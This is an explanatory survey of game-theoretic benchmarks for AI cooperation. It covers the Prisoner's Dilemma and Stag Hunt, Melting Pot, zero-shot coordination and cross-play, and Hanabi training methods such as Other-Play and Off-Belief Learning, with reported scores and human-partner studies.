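# Mixed-motive games as testbeds for AI cooperation: what Hanabi, Melting Pot and similar benchmarks measure

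## Games with shared and conflicting interests, and the case for testing AI with them

In a mixed-motive game, players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, so all can gain from cooperating but each may be tempted not to. AI researchers use these games, along with purely cooperative games in which all players receive the same score, to test whether AI agents can work with one another and with people. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, from a small neural network trained on one game to a large language model that plays through text. The best-known tests include the card game Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked, the board game Diplomacy, and Melting Pot, a suite of small simulated worlds from DeepMind. Each reduces social behaviour to a score, and it is often unclear what a high score is evidence of.

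### Types of game

Game theory describes an interaction by its players, the actions open to them and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written largely at DeepMind, sorts games by how far the players' payoffs rise and fall together. Constant-sum games such as chess are at one extreme. Their payoffs always add up to the same total (zero, in zero-sum games), so one player's gain is the other's loss. Purely cooperative games are at the other extreme, and mixed-motive games are in between.

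That space is large. When two players have two actions each and only their rankings of the four possible outcomes matter, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by combining against the third.

The simplest purely cooperative game is pure coordination. The tables below list the row player's payoff first in each cell.

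| Pure coordination | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers on a narrow road face this game. Neither cares which side they use as long as their choices are compatible, so they need a convention, a shared and partly arbitrary understanding of who does what.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. These payoffs come from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*:

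| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare, because in either case neither player gains by switching alone. If a hunter believes the partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* from hunting stag and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds one half. Both players prefer to hunt stag together, but a lack of trust is enough to prevent it.

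The Prisoner's Dilemma adds temptation:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the standard example of a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Leibo and colleagues separate two motives for defecting, greed (exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one) and fear (mutual defection beats being exploited). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and Chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve but they crash if neither does, has only greed.

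The boundaries between these games depend on what the players care about. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write a player's payoff in a mixed-motive game as a weighted sum:

payoff = α × (private payoff) + (1 − α) × (shared payoff)

Suppose the shared payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above is the average of the two players' payoffs. With α above 0.6, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it becomes Chicken, because a player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Below 0.2, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. This matters for testing because researchers sometimes train agents on the group's reward and then place them among players who pursue their own.

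### Three scores for the same play

Unlike a purely cooperative game, in which all players share one score, a mixed-motive game has several scores, and the agent that does best on one may not do best on another.

As an example, three agents each play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against the same kind of partner. The partner defects until the agent first defects, then cooperates from the next round on. One agent always cooperates, one always defects, and one plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

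| Agent | Own payoff | Rounds in which it cooperates | Total for both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Always defects | 46 | 0% | 47 |
| Tit-for-tat | 27 | 80% | 54 |

A different strategy scores highest in each column. The constant cooperator never provokes the partner into changing, so it earns nothing in ten rounds. The constant defector earns 1 in the first round and 5 in each of the other nine. Tit-for-tat earns 0, 1 and 5 in the first three rounds, then it and the partner both cooperate for the remaining seven.

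The ranking also depends on the partner. When the same three agents play against a tit-for-tat player, the constant defector earns 14 and the other two earn 30 each. The defector falls from first place to last on its own payoff, even though its policy (the complete rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed) is unchanged.

Measures of cooperation disagree in the same way for trained agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones trained to maximise the whole group's reward. Among unfamiliar players, the prosocial agents earned less reward on average than the selfish ones, but the unfamiliar players earned more. Which kind of agent is "better at cooperating" therefore depends on whose reward the researcher counts. One response is to look beyond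 outcomes. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of mixed-motive games for language models, analyses an agent's stated reasons and messages as well as its moves. This helps distinguish an agent that reciprocates from a defector that got lucky, although a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its moves.

### Learning alone and meeting strangers

Many of the agents in these tests use reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the long run. It learns which moves are good by trial and error, without being told.

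An agent learning a game needs someone to play with, and the usual choice is self-play, in which it trains with copies of itself or with other agents that are learning alongside it. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but in cooperative games it tends to teach agents conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing otherwise. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. But the nine are interchangeable, so a pair trained separately will probably settle on a different one. Strangers who pick among the nine at random match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.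 The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but agents trained by ordinary self-play never choose it.

Hu and colleagues call this problem zero-shot coordination: coordinating with a new partner from the first game, with no prior agreement or practice together. (In their version the designers may agree on a general training method beforehand, but on nothing specific to the game.) Researchers measure it by cross-play, that is, by testing an agent with partners that were trained or built separately. If they carry out *S* separate training runs, and *J*(*i*, *j*) is the score when a player from run *i* meets one from run *j*, then

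self-play score = average of *J*(*i*, *i*) over all runs

cross-play score = average of *J*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

The difference between agents' scores with their training partners and their scores with independently trained partners shows how much of their performance depends on private conventions. For self-play agents in the lever game, the difference is about 0.89 out of 1.

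In most cross-play studies, the "strangers" come from the same code run with different random numbers, so they are more alike than the term implies. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this inflates the scores in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained 176 policies from 22 variants of one program, discarded the 11 variants that played badly even with themselves, and paired up the rest in Yokai, a cooperative game. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 together and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. This suggests that coding details matter little in this game with this training method, but it doesn't show how such agents would do with people or with agents that learned by a different method.

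A good partner also needs some theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend, and to act on it. These beliefs can nest (I think that you think that I know), and Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can follow at least seven levels. Deeper reasoning does not always help. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, defecting in the last round is safe because the other player can no longer retaliate. A player who foresees this has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who reason about each other less deeply can keep cooperating and end up with higher payoffs.

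### Why test cooperation separately

The case for these benchmarks starts with the situations AI systems will face. A self-driving car crossing several lanes needs another driver to make room, and that driver will do so only if confident that the car will keep moving. The Melting Pot paper, by Leibo and colleagues, points out that the manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so it has to build them for both. Mixed motives are plainer in agents that negotiate for people. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which introduces a territorial conquest game for language models, describes a hypothetical summit where AI agents bargain for governments and must build relationships and avoid deadlock while still getting a good deal for their own side.

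Skill at chess or Go is poor evidence of this ability, because a method can excel at finding equilibria in those games without addressing the central difficulty of cooperation. In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and neither player is worse off if the two have learned different equilibria. The lever game has neither property. Everyone pulling lever three is an equilibrium, and so is everyone pulling lever seven, but a player from one group who meets a player from the other gets nothing.

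Dafoe and colleagues argued that the field had leaned towards conflict. In a rough count of the multi-agent papers cited by machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, 10–15% were about games of pure conflict, compared with 2% of those cited by economics papers. They granted that such games were a productive starting point because they are so tractable, but thought them rare in real life.

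AI may need separate tests of cooperation because general ability may not bring cooperative ability with it. Dafoe and five co-authors took this view in a 2021 commentary in *Nature*. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they thought cooperative intelligence unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Some later evidence supports them. *CooperBench* (January 2026), a test of coding agents, found that agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. Coding agents have improved quickly since, so the gap may no longer be as large, but the result does show that models able to do a task alone can still fail at sharing it.

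Dafoe and colleagues wanted test settings that are learnable, measurable and hard enough to be interesting, and in which cooperative skill is crucial to success. Games fit that description and are inexpensive to run. A researcher can rerun one thousands of times, or change the partner and hold everything else fixed. Robert Axelrod's 1980 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, which tit-for-tat won, compared only 14 strategies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* describes a recent study that compared 195. Classic games also come with theoretical predictions and decades of data on how people play them.

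### Objections

An obvious objection is that games leave out most of what makes cooperation hard. Leibo and colleagues themselves raised it about payoff tables in 2017. A table reduces cooperation to a single move, whereas real cooperation takes place over time and comes in degrees. People also see only part of what others are doing, and they can react to what someone is starting to do.

To address this, the researchers used richer games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself. Agents learned to fire often if they trained where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and they were less aggressive if they trained where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, agents hunt prey and both earn a reward if they are close together at the capture. Both games reduce to a Prisoner's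 Dilemma when summarised as payoff tables, yet the same change in conditions can make cooperation more likely in one and less likely in the other. The richer games therefore recovered part of what the tables leave out. However, a payoff table defines which action is defection, whereas in Gathering the researchers had to choose a measure (how often an agent fires) and a threshold. Gathering is also still very different from a trade negotiation.

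Another worry, to which Dafoe and colleagues devote a section, is that the tests might succeed and the skill they promote might be dangerous. Cooperation helps those inside the group but can hurt those outside it, as when sellers collude on prices. The component skills can also be used for harm. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Punishment often helps sustain cooperation, so it may be difficult to train agents to cooperate without also training them to punish.

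They reply with the hypothesis that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to do good on balance. Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, just as two chess players who both improve stay evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. In both biological and human history, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. They also suggest favouring skills that lean towards cooperation, such as the ability to make binding contracts among many parties rather than one-sided commitments.

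The cancelling argument depends heavily on the condition "broadly distributed". It fails if a few firms or states have far better negotiating agents than everyone else, which is more likely early in the life of a technology. Collusion is also a problem for benchmarks, because a group total includes only the players in the game. If two agents play sellers and no agent plays the customers, sellers who fix prices can get a perfect score for cooperation.

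### Two definitions of cooperative intelligence

The organisers of two contests have tried to define the ability they want to measure. Both start from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Both extend it to include a wide range of other agents, but they differ in what else they add.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", with social welfare taken to be the sum of all players' rewards. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for goals achieved through mutual gains, across different settings and partners. An agent that gains 5 points by making another player lose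 2 raises the sum of rewards, but the gain is not mutual.

The definitions differ more when they are used for scoring. Trivedi and colleagues ranked entries by the average reward of only the agents under test. To connect that number with welfare, they kept to situations in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting social welfare. Smith and colleagues set a stricter condition, that an agent should do well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. The ten-round example above satisfies the looser condition, since tit-for-tat and its partner both do well. It fails the stricter one because the constant defector does better still and leaves its partner with a single point. Under the looser condition, an agent can therefore score highly by exploiting others, and the designers have to rule that out scenario by scenario. The stricter condition avoids this problem in principle,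 but it requires the designers to know in advance which behaviour counts as cooperative.

Neither definition fits purely cooperative games well. In Hanabi or Overcooked, no player can gain at a partner's expense, so a high score shows that an agent can coordinate but not that it would pass up such a gain. The main benchmarks divide as follows.

| Benchmark | What the players do | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
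| Hanabi | Give hints so that partners can play cards they cannot see | Purely cooperative |
| Overcooked | Prepare and serve dishes in a shared kitchen | Purely cooperative |
| Melting Pot | Act in many small worlds, with 2 to 16 players | All types, including purely competitive |
| Melting Pot contest (2023) | Act in four of those worlds, one with a shared river to keep clean | Mixed-motive |
| Concordia contest (2024) | Haggle, organise and persuade in ordinary language | Mixed-motive |
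| Diplomacy | Form and break alliances in a war for Europe | Mixed-motive: rivals for victory who gain by allying |
| Resource games for language models | Draw on a common stock that overuse destroys | Mixed-motive (social dilemma) |
| Repeated dilemmas for language models | Play many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives | Mixed-motive (mostly social dilemmas) |

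## Hanabi scores with copies and with strangers

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share one score, so it is purely cooperative. It became a standard AI test after *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for theory of mind. The paper set one task of scoring highly in self-play and another of scoring highly with unfamiliar partners. An agent can get a near-perfect score in self-play and almost nothing with unfamiliar partners.

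### Rules and the need for implicit meaning

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, for a maximum of 25. Players hold four or five cards each, facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

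- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away and the team recovers a token.
- **Play.** If the card is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or one round after the deck runs out. A team that loses its third life scores zero under the official rules, although some researchers count the cards it had already played.

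Hints are too scarce to identify every card. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game. Only 25 of the 50 cards are surplus, and in a two-player game at least eight of those are still in the players' hands when the deck runs out, which leaves at most 17 to discard for hint tokens. Adding the eight starting tokens and four from completed stacks gives 29. The team needs to know both the colour and the rank of 25 cards, and 29 hints are too few for that, even though one hint can cover several cards.

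Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card early in the game, the player holding it can reasonably guess that it is playable now, because the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy take turns in that order. The red stack is empty, and the only 2 that can be played is the white one. Ben's newest card is the red 1, and Cy holds the red 2.

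1. Ana tells Cy that one of his cards is a 2.
2. Cy assumes that she means it is playable, so he takes it for the white 2. If he played it now, the team would lose a life.
3. Ben can see that the card is the red 2 and that Cy is about to make a mistake. He asks himself why Ana would cause that. Her hint makes sense only if somebody plays the red 1 first, and Ben is the only player with a turn before Cy.
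4. Ben concludes that he holds the red 1, presumably as his newest card, and plays it without anyone having told him anything about it.
5. Cy plays his 2 on top of it.

Ana has spent one token and the team has played two cards. For this to work, she had to predict what Ben would conclude about what Cy would conclude, and the players needed a convention that the unmentioned card is the newest one.

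### Self-play scores, from 2019 onwards

Bard and colleagues compared three learning programs with four that people had written by hand. These are the average scores they reported for self-play:

| Program | Type | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Learned | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | Learned | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | Learned | 23.92 | – | – | – |
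| SmartBot | Hand-written | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | Hand-written, human-style conventions | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
| HatBot | Hand-written, hat code | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat | Hand-written, hat code | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |

Rainbow and ACHA are general reinforcement learning methods. Rainbow trained on 100 million moves and ACHA on 20 billion, but ACHA still scored lower than every hand-written program in games of three or more players. BAD (the Bayesian Action Decoder) estimates everyone's hidden cards using only information that all the players share. After each move, it updates the estimate by working out which hands would have led the player to make that move. BAD had the best two-player score, but its developers had not tried it with larger teams.

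Learning programs soon caught up. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues ran a simple existing method on faster software for 40 hours and averaged 24.27 with two players and 24.32 with three. Other researchers added search, in which a program simulates how the game might continue before choosing a move. Bard and colleagues cite a five-player program by Bouzy that combined search with the hat code and averaged 24.92, though under a slightly looser hint rule. In December 2019, researchers at Facebook used search to beat the record that WTFWThat's developer had held since 2016. There is little left to gain, because some deck orders make a score of 25 impossible.

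### A near-perfect score from arithmetic

The hat code takes its name from puzzles in which each person sees everyone's hat except their own. Cox and colleagues applied the idea to Hanabi in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015), and one of their two strategies got all 25 points in 75% of simulated games.

To use the version that recommends actions in a five-player game, where each player holds four cards, the players agree beforehand on a rule that assigns every possible hand a number from 0 to 7. Numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard your first, second, third or fourth card". The players also number the eight kinds of hint, since a player can give a colour hint or a rank hint to any of four teammates.

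On her turn, Ana applies the rule to the four hands she can see and gets 2 for Ben, 5 for Cy, 0 for Dee and 6 for Eli. These add up to 13, and 13 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8 (13 is 5 modulo 8). She therefore gives hint number 5, which might be a colour hint to Cy. Each teammate can see every hand that went into the sum except their own, so each can subtract:

| Player | Numbers the player can work out | Their sum | 5 minus the sum, modulo 8 | Action |
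|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5, 0, 6 | 11 | 2 | Play third card |
| Cy | 2, 0, 6 | 8 | 5 | Discard second card |
| Dee | 2, 5, 6 | 13 | 0 | Play first card |
| Eli | 2, 5, 0 | 7 | 6 | Discard third card |

Ana has used one token to give four people an instruction each. WTFWThat uses similar arithmetic to send facts about the cards instead of instructions, which takes more bookkeeping than people can manage during a game. It got a perfect score in 91.5% of five-player games.

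Hat-guessing requires very little theory of mind. Ben has to know which cards the others can see, but he never has to ask why Ana gave her hint or what she wants. A score of 24.89 is good evidence that a team shares an efficient code, but weak evidence of anything else. Will, who blogs about the game, writes that even players who use conventions tend to frown on hat-guessing for "reducing the game to just math".

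A newcomer could work out most of a finesse by asking what a helpful partner must have meant, even though the finesse is arguably also a convention and enthusiasts write guides to it. The same reasoning would not tell anyone that a colour hint to Cy means Ben should play his third card. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners signal playable cards, and act on such signals, in their very first game, but concede that the role of theory of mind in this is hard to quantify.

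### What happened when agents met strangers

Bard and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar partners, using ten ACHA agents from separate training runs and the best Rainbow agent. Each agent played 1,000 two-player games with every other agent. The agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but most scored barely above zero with one another, and some got essentially nothing with any other agent. The same thing happened in four-player games when one agent joined three copies of another.

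The agents had learned incompatible conventions. One ACHA agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could discard the fourth card. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Either convention works if both players use it, as they always do in self-play, so chance during training determines which one an agent learns. If the first agent gives a colour hint to the second, the second may play a card that the first was signalling it to discard.

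The scoring rule makes the collapse look more complete than it was. Partners who misread hints play wrong cards and lose lives, and a team that loses its third life gets zero even if it has already played ten cards correctly. Bard and colleagues say that this rule matters little in self-play but considerably with strangers. The test also didn't measure adaptation. Bard and colleagues had recommended letting an agent first watch ten games between its future teammates, but neither ACHA nor Rainbow could use those games.

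The hand-written programs were no more flexible. SmartBot crashed when paired with ACHA, because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible. With simple fixes for the crash, the pair scored zero.

Agents that were better at self-play still scored poorly with strangers. The Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, was a leading method in 2019. During training, agents make some random moves to explore, which makes their deliberate moves harder to interpret. SAD therefore also shows teammates the move the agent would have made if it weren't exploring. In the 2020 paper that introduced the lever game, Hu and colleagues found that SAD agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pairing, an agent gave a hint that meant "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second".

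### Other-Play

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed in that paper, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Then

self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave it unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after one of these relabellings. In the lever game, relabelling at random makes a partner that always pulls lever three equally likely to pull any of the nine interchangeable levers. No relabelling in Φ moves the 0.9 lever, so Other-Play agents learn to pull it.

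In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. At the start of each training game, the program shuffles the colour names separately for each player, so a card that one player sees as red may be green to the other. A convention such as "red means play your first card" then fails, because the partner may see the hint as a different colour. The shuffling does not affect rank hints.

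Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. In the auxiliary task listed in the table, the agent also predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or neither.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
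| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have similar self-play scores, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. The auxiliary task alone helped more than Other-Play alone. It pushes agents to rely on what they know about their cards. Part of the improvement to 22.07 therefore comes from a technique designed specifically for Hanabi.

Other-Play needs the game's symmetries as input. These are easy to specify for card colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding an environment's symmetries is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to learned symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

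Other-Play also doesn't remove some arbitrary conventions. The convention "any colour hint means play your fifth card" treats all colours alike, so shuffling the colours doesn't change it. One of the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play learned this convention, and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group.

### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning, from the 2021 paper of that name, needs no list of symmetries. The agent draws inferences from its partner's past moves as if a fixed baseline policy, π₀, had made them, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on.

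Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5 points.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10. But some pairs learn that "on" means dog and others that it means cat, so when players from different pairs meet, they lose 10 about half the time. Suppose instead that the baseline policy is random. Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it on at random, so he learns nothing from it. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. For Alice, the light is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth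 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier, which works with any partner who reasons the same way.

In general, let *o* be everything a player has observed, and *h* a possible arrangement of the cards the player cannot see. The value of an action *a* is

*Q*(*a* | *o*) = Σ*ₕ* *B*(*h* | *o*) × *V*(*h*, *a*)

*B*(*h* | *o*) is the probability of *h* if everyone has followed π₀ so far. *V*(*h*, *a*) is the expected score from taking action *a* when the hidden cards are *h* and everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The new policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *T* is a small positive number, so it nearly always picks the best one.

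Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ and *T* lead to only one π₁. No moves follow the last turn, so *Q* depends only on π₀ and the rules, and this fixes the policy for that turn. The policy for the turn before depends only on π₀ and the part already fixed, and so on back to the start. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from errors in learning.

With a random π₀, the result is a "grounded" policy, called level 1. If a partner says that a card is green, the agent concludes only that it is green. Level 2 repeats the process with level 1 as the baseline, so the agent assumes that its partner had sensible reasons for each hint. Each further level uses the one below it as its baseline.

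The agents played two-player Hanabi, with five training runs per method. They also played with three outside partners. Rank Bot uses rank hints to signal playable cards, Color Bot uses colour hints, and Clone Bot imitates recorded human games. K-level agents, included for comparison, learn by responding to a partner one level below them.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
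|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-Belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 is a useful baseline for other Hanabi scores. It infers nothing from its partner's choices and still scores nearly 21 points, slightly more than Rainbow did in 2019. Level 4 scores only about 3 points more. Most of a good two-player score therefore comes from giving useful hints, counting cards and playing safely, and inferring a partner's intentions adds only the last few points.

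Off-Belief Learning assumes that both designers start from the same baseline and that players take turns. If players act simultaneously, as in the lever game, the method is no different from self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one player as moving first, out of the other's sight, but this does not help in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, so each of the nine identical levers is worth 0.1 and the tenth only 0.09. The second player therefore picks among the nine with no reason to prefer any of them, the first does best to do the same, and they average 0.11. The method gives every designer the same policy here, but that policy scores far below the 0.9 that Other-Play earns.

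### Is cross-play a fair test of meeting strangers?

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-shot coordination as working with new partners "trained with the same algorithm". Cross-play between runs is a fair test of that, but a much weaker test of playing with strangers who learned the game in another way.

If two people download the same program separately, their copies will cooperate almost perfectly without having practised together, because they contain the same code. Zero-shot coordination excludes this by forbidding designers to agree on anything specific to the game. But a learning algorithm can also lead every run to the same habits without anyone intending it. Rainbow agents learned nearly identical strategies in every run, and Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently end up signalling with rank hints, although nothing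 in the Other-Play formula requires it. The Other-Play agents score 21.77 with one another and 4.05 with Color Bot. They also score 22.81 with Rank Bot, but Rank Bot is itself one of the five Other-Play agents, so that score doesn't show that they can cooperate with agents that have different habits.

Agents with higher cross-play scores can be worse partners for unfamiliar players. In the table, K-level agents score about 4.6 points less than Other-Play agents in cross-play, but about 8 more with Color Bot and 4.5 more with Clone Bot. Off-Belief agents score higher with those two bots than either K-level or Other-Play agents, but from level 2 to level 4 their cross-play score rises while their score with Rank Bot falls.

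Wolski and colleagues found that coding details make little difference, but this does not settle the question, because all their agents used Other-Play. They leave open whether the result holds for Off-Belief Learning. A low cross-play score is still informative, because an agent that fails with another run of its own algorithm is unlikely to do well with anyone else. To learn more from a high score, researchers need to test the agent with partners that don't use its algorithm. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports Hanabi tests with 40 partners that were not trained for zero-shot coordination. Human partners are harder still. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a contest in which an Off-Belief agent scored about 4 points less than the winner, which scored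 16.5.

Scores alone do not reveal which conventions two players share. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure this more directly:

convention gap = failure rate predicted from literal information − actual failure rate

Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and rank 2 to 5, and the next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. If eight unseen cards fit the hints and three of them are playable, the chance of failure is 5/8 given only what the hints literally say. A player who keeps succeeding with such cards must be getting information from somewhere else, such as the partner's choice of hint. That success does not prove that the players agreed on a convention, because it could also come from a partner who tends to hint playable cards.

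The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 and 21.7 for level 5, which was added to the series later. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) traced three quarters of level 5's gap to one situation, where the agent plays a card immediately after a colour hint about it. If the hints carried only their literal meaning, those plays should fail 41% of the time, but they fail 0.8% of the time. In effect, the agents have learned that a colour hint means "play this". That probably explains why Off-Belief agents score so well with Color Bot and less well with Rank Bot.

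People who play on the website hanab.live had a larger gap, of 26.2 points, although level 5 scores higher on average (24.16 against 18.52). Much of what sets these players apart is the finesse, which in its two-player form uses a hint about one card to prompt the partner to play a different card that nobody has mentioned. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played such a card straight after a colour hint about another. Based only on what the hints literally said, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Level 5 rarely attempts the move, possibly because Off-Belief agents interpret each hint as if the level below had given it. If no level starts using hints this way, no later level can learn to read them. The site's community publishes and teaches its conventions, so two human players who have never met may still have learned the finesse from the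 same guide.

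## Hanabi with people and language models

Researchers have tested Hanabi agents with people much less often than with other agents, because each session takes hours. The few early studies found that good cross-play scores did not make an agent a good partner for people. More recent work has used simulated people as partners and tested language models not trained specifically for the game.

### Human teammates

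In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play two-player games with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, one of the hand-written programs. Other-Play had the best cross-play results at the time, so the researchers expected people to score higher with it and like it more. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and answered a questionnaire after every game.

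Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable and thought it understood them better. Experienced players rated Other-Play especially badly. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. Together, they had scored 195 points in nine games with Other-Play and 111 in nine with SmartBot.

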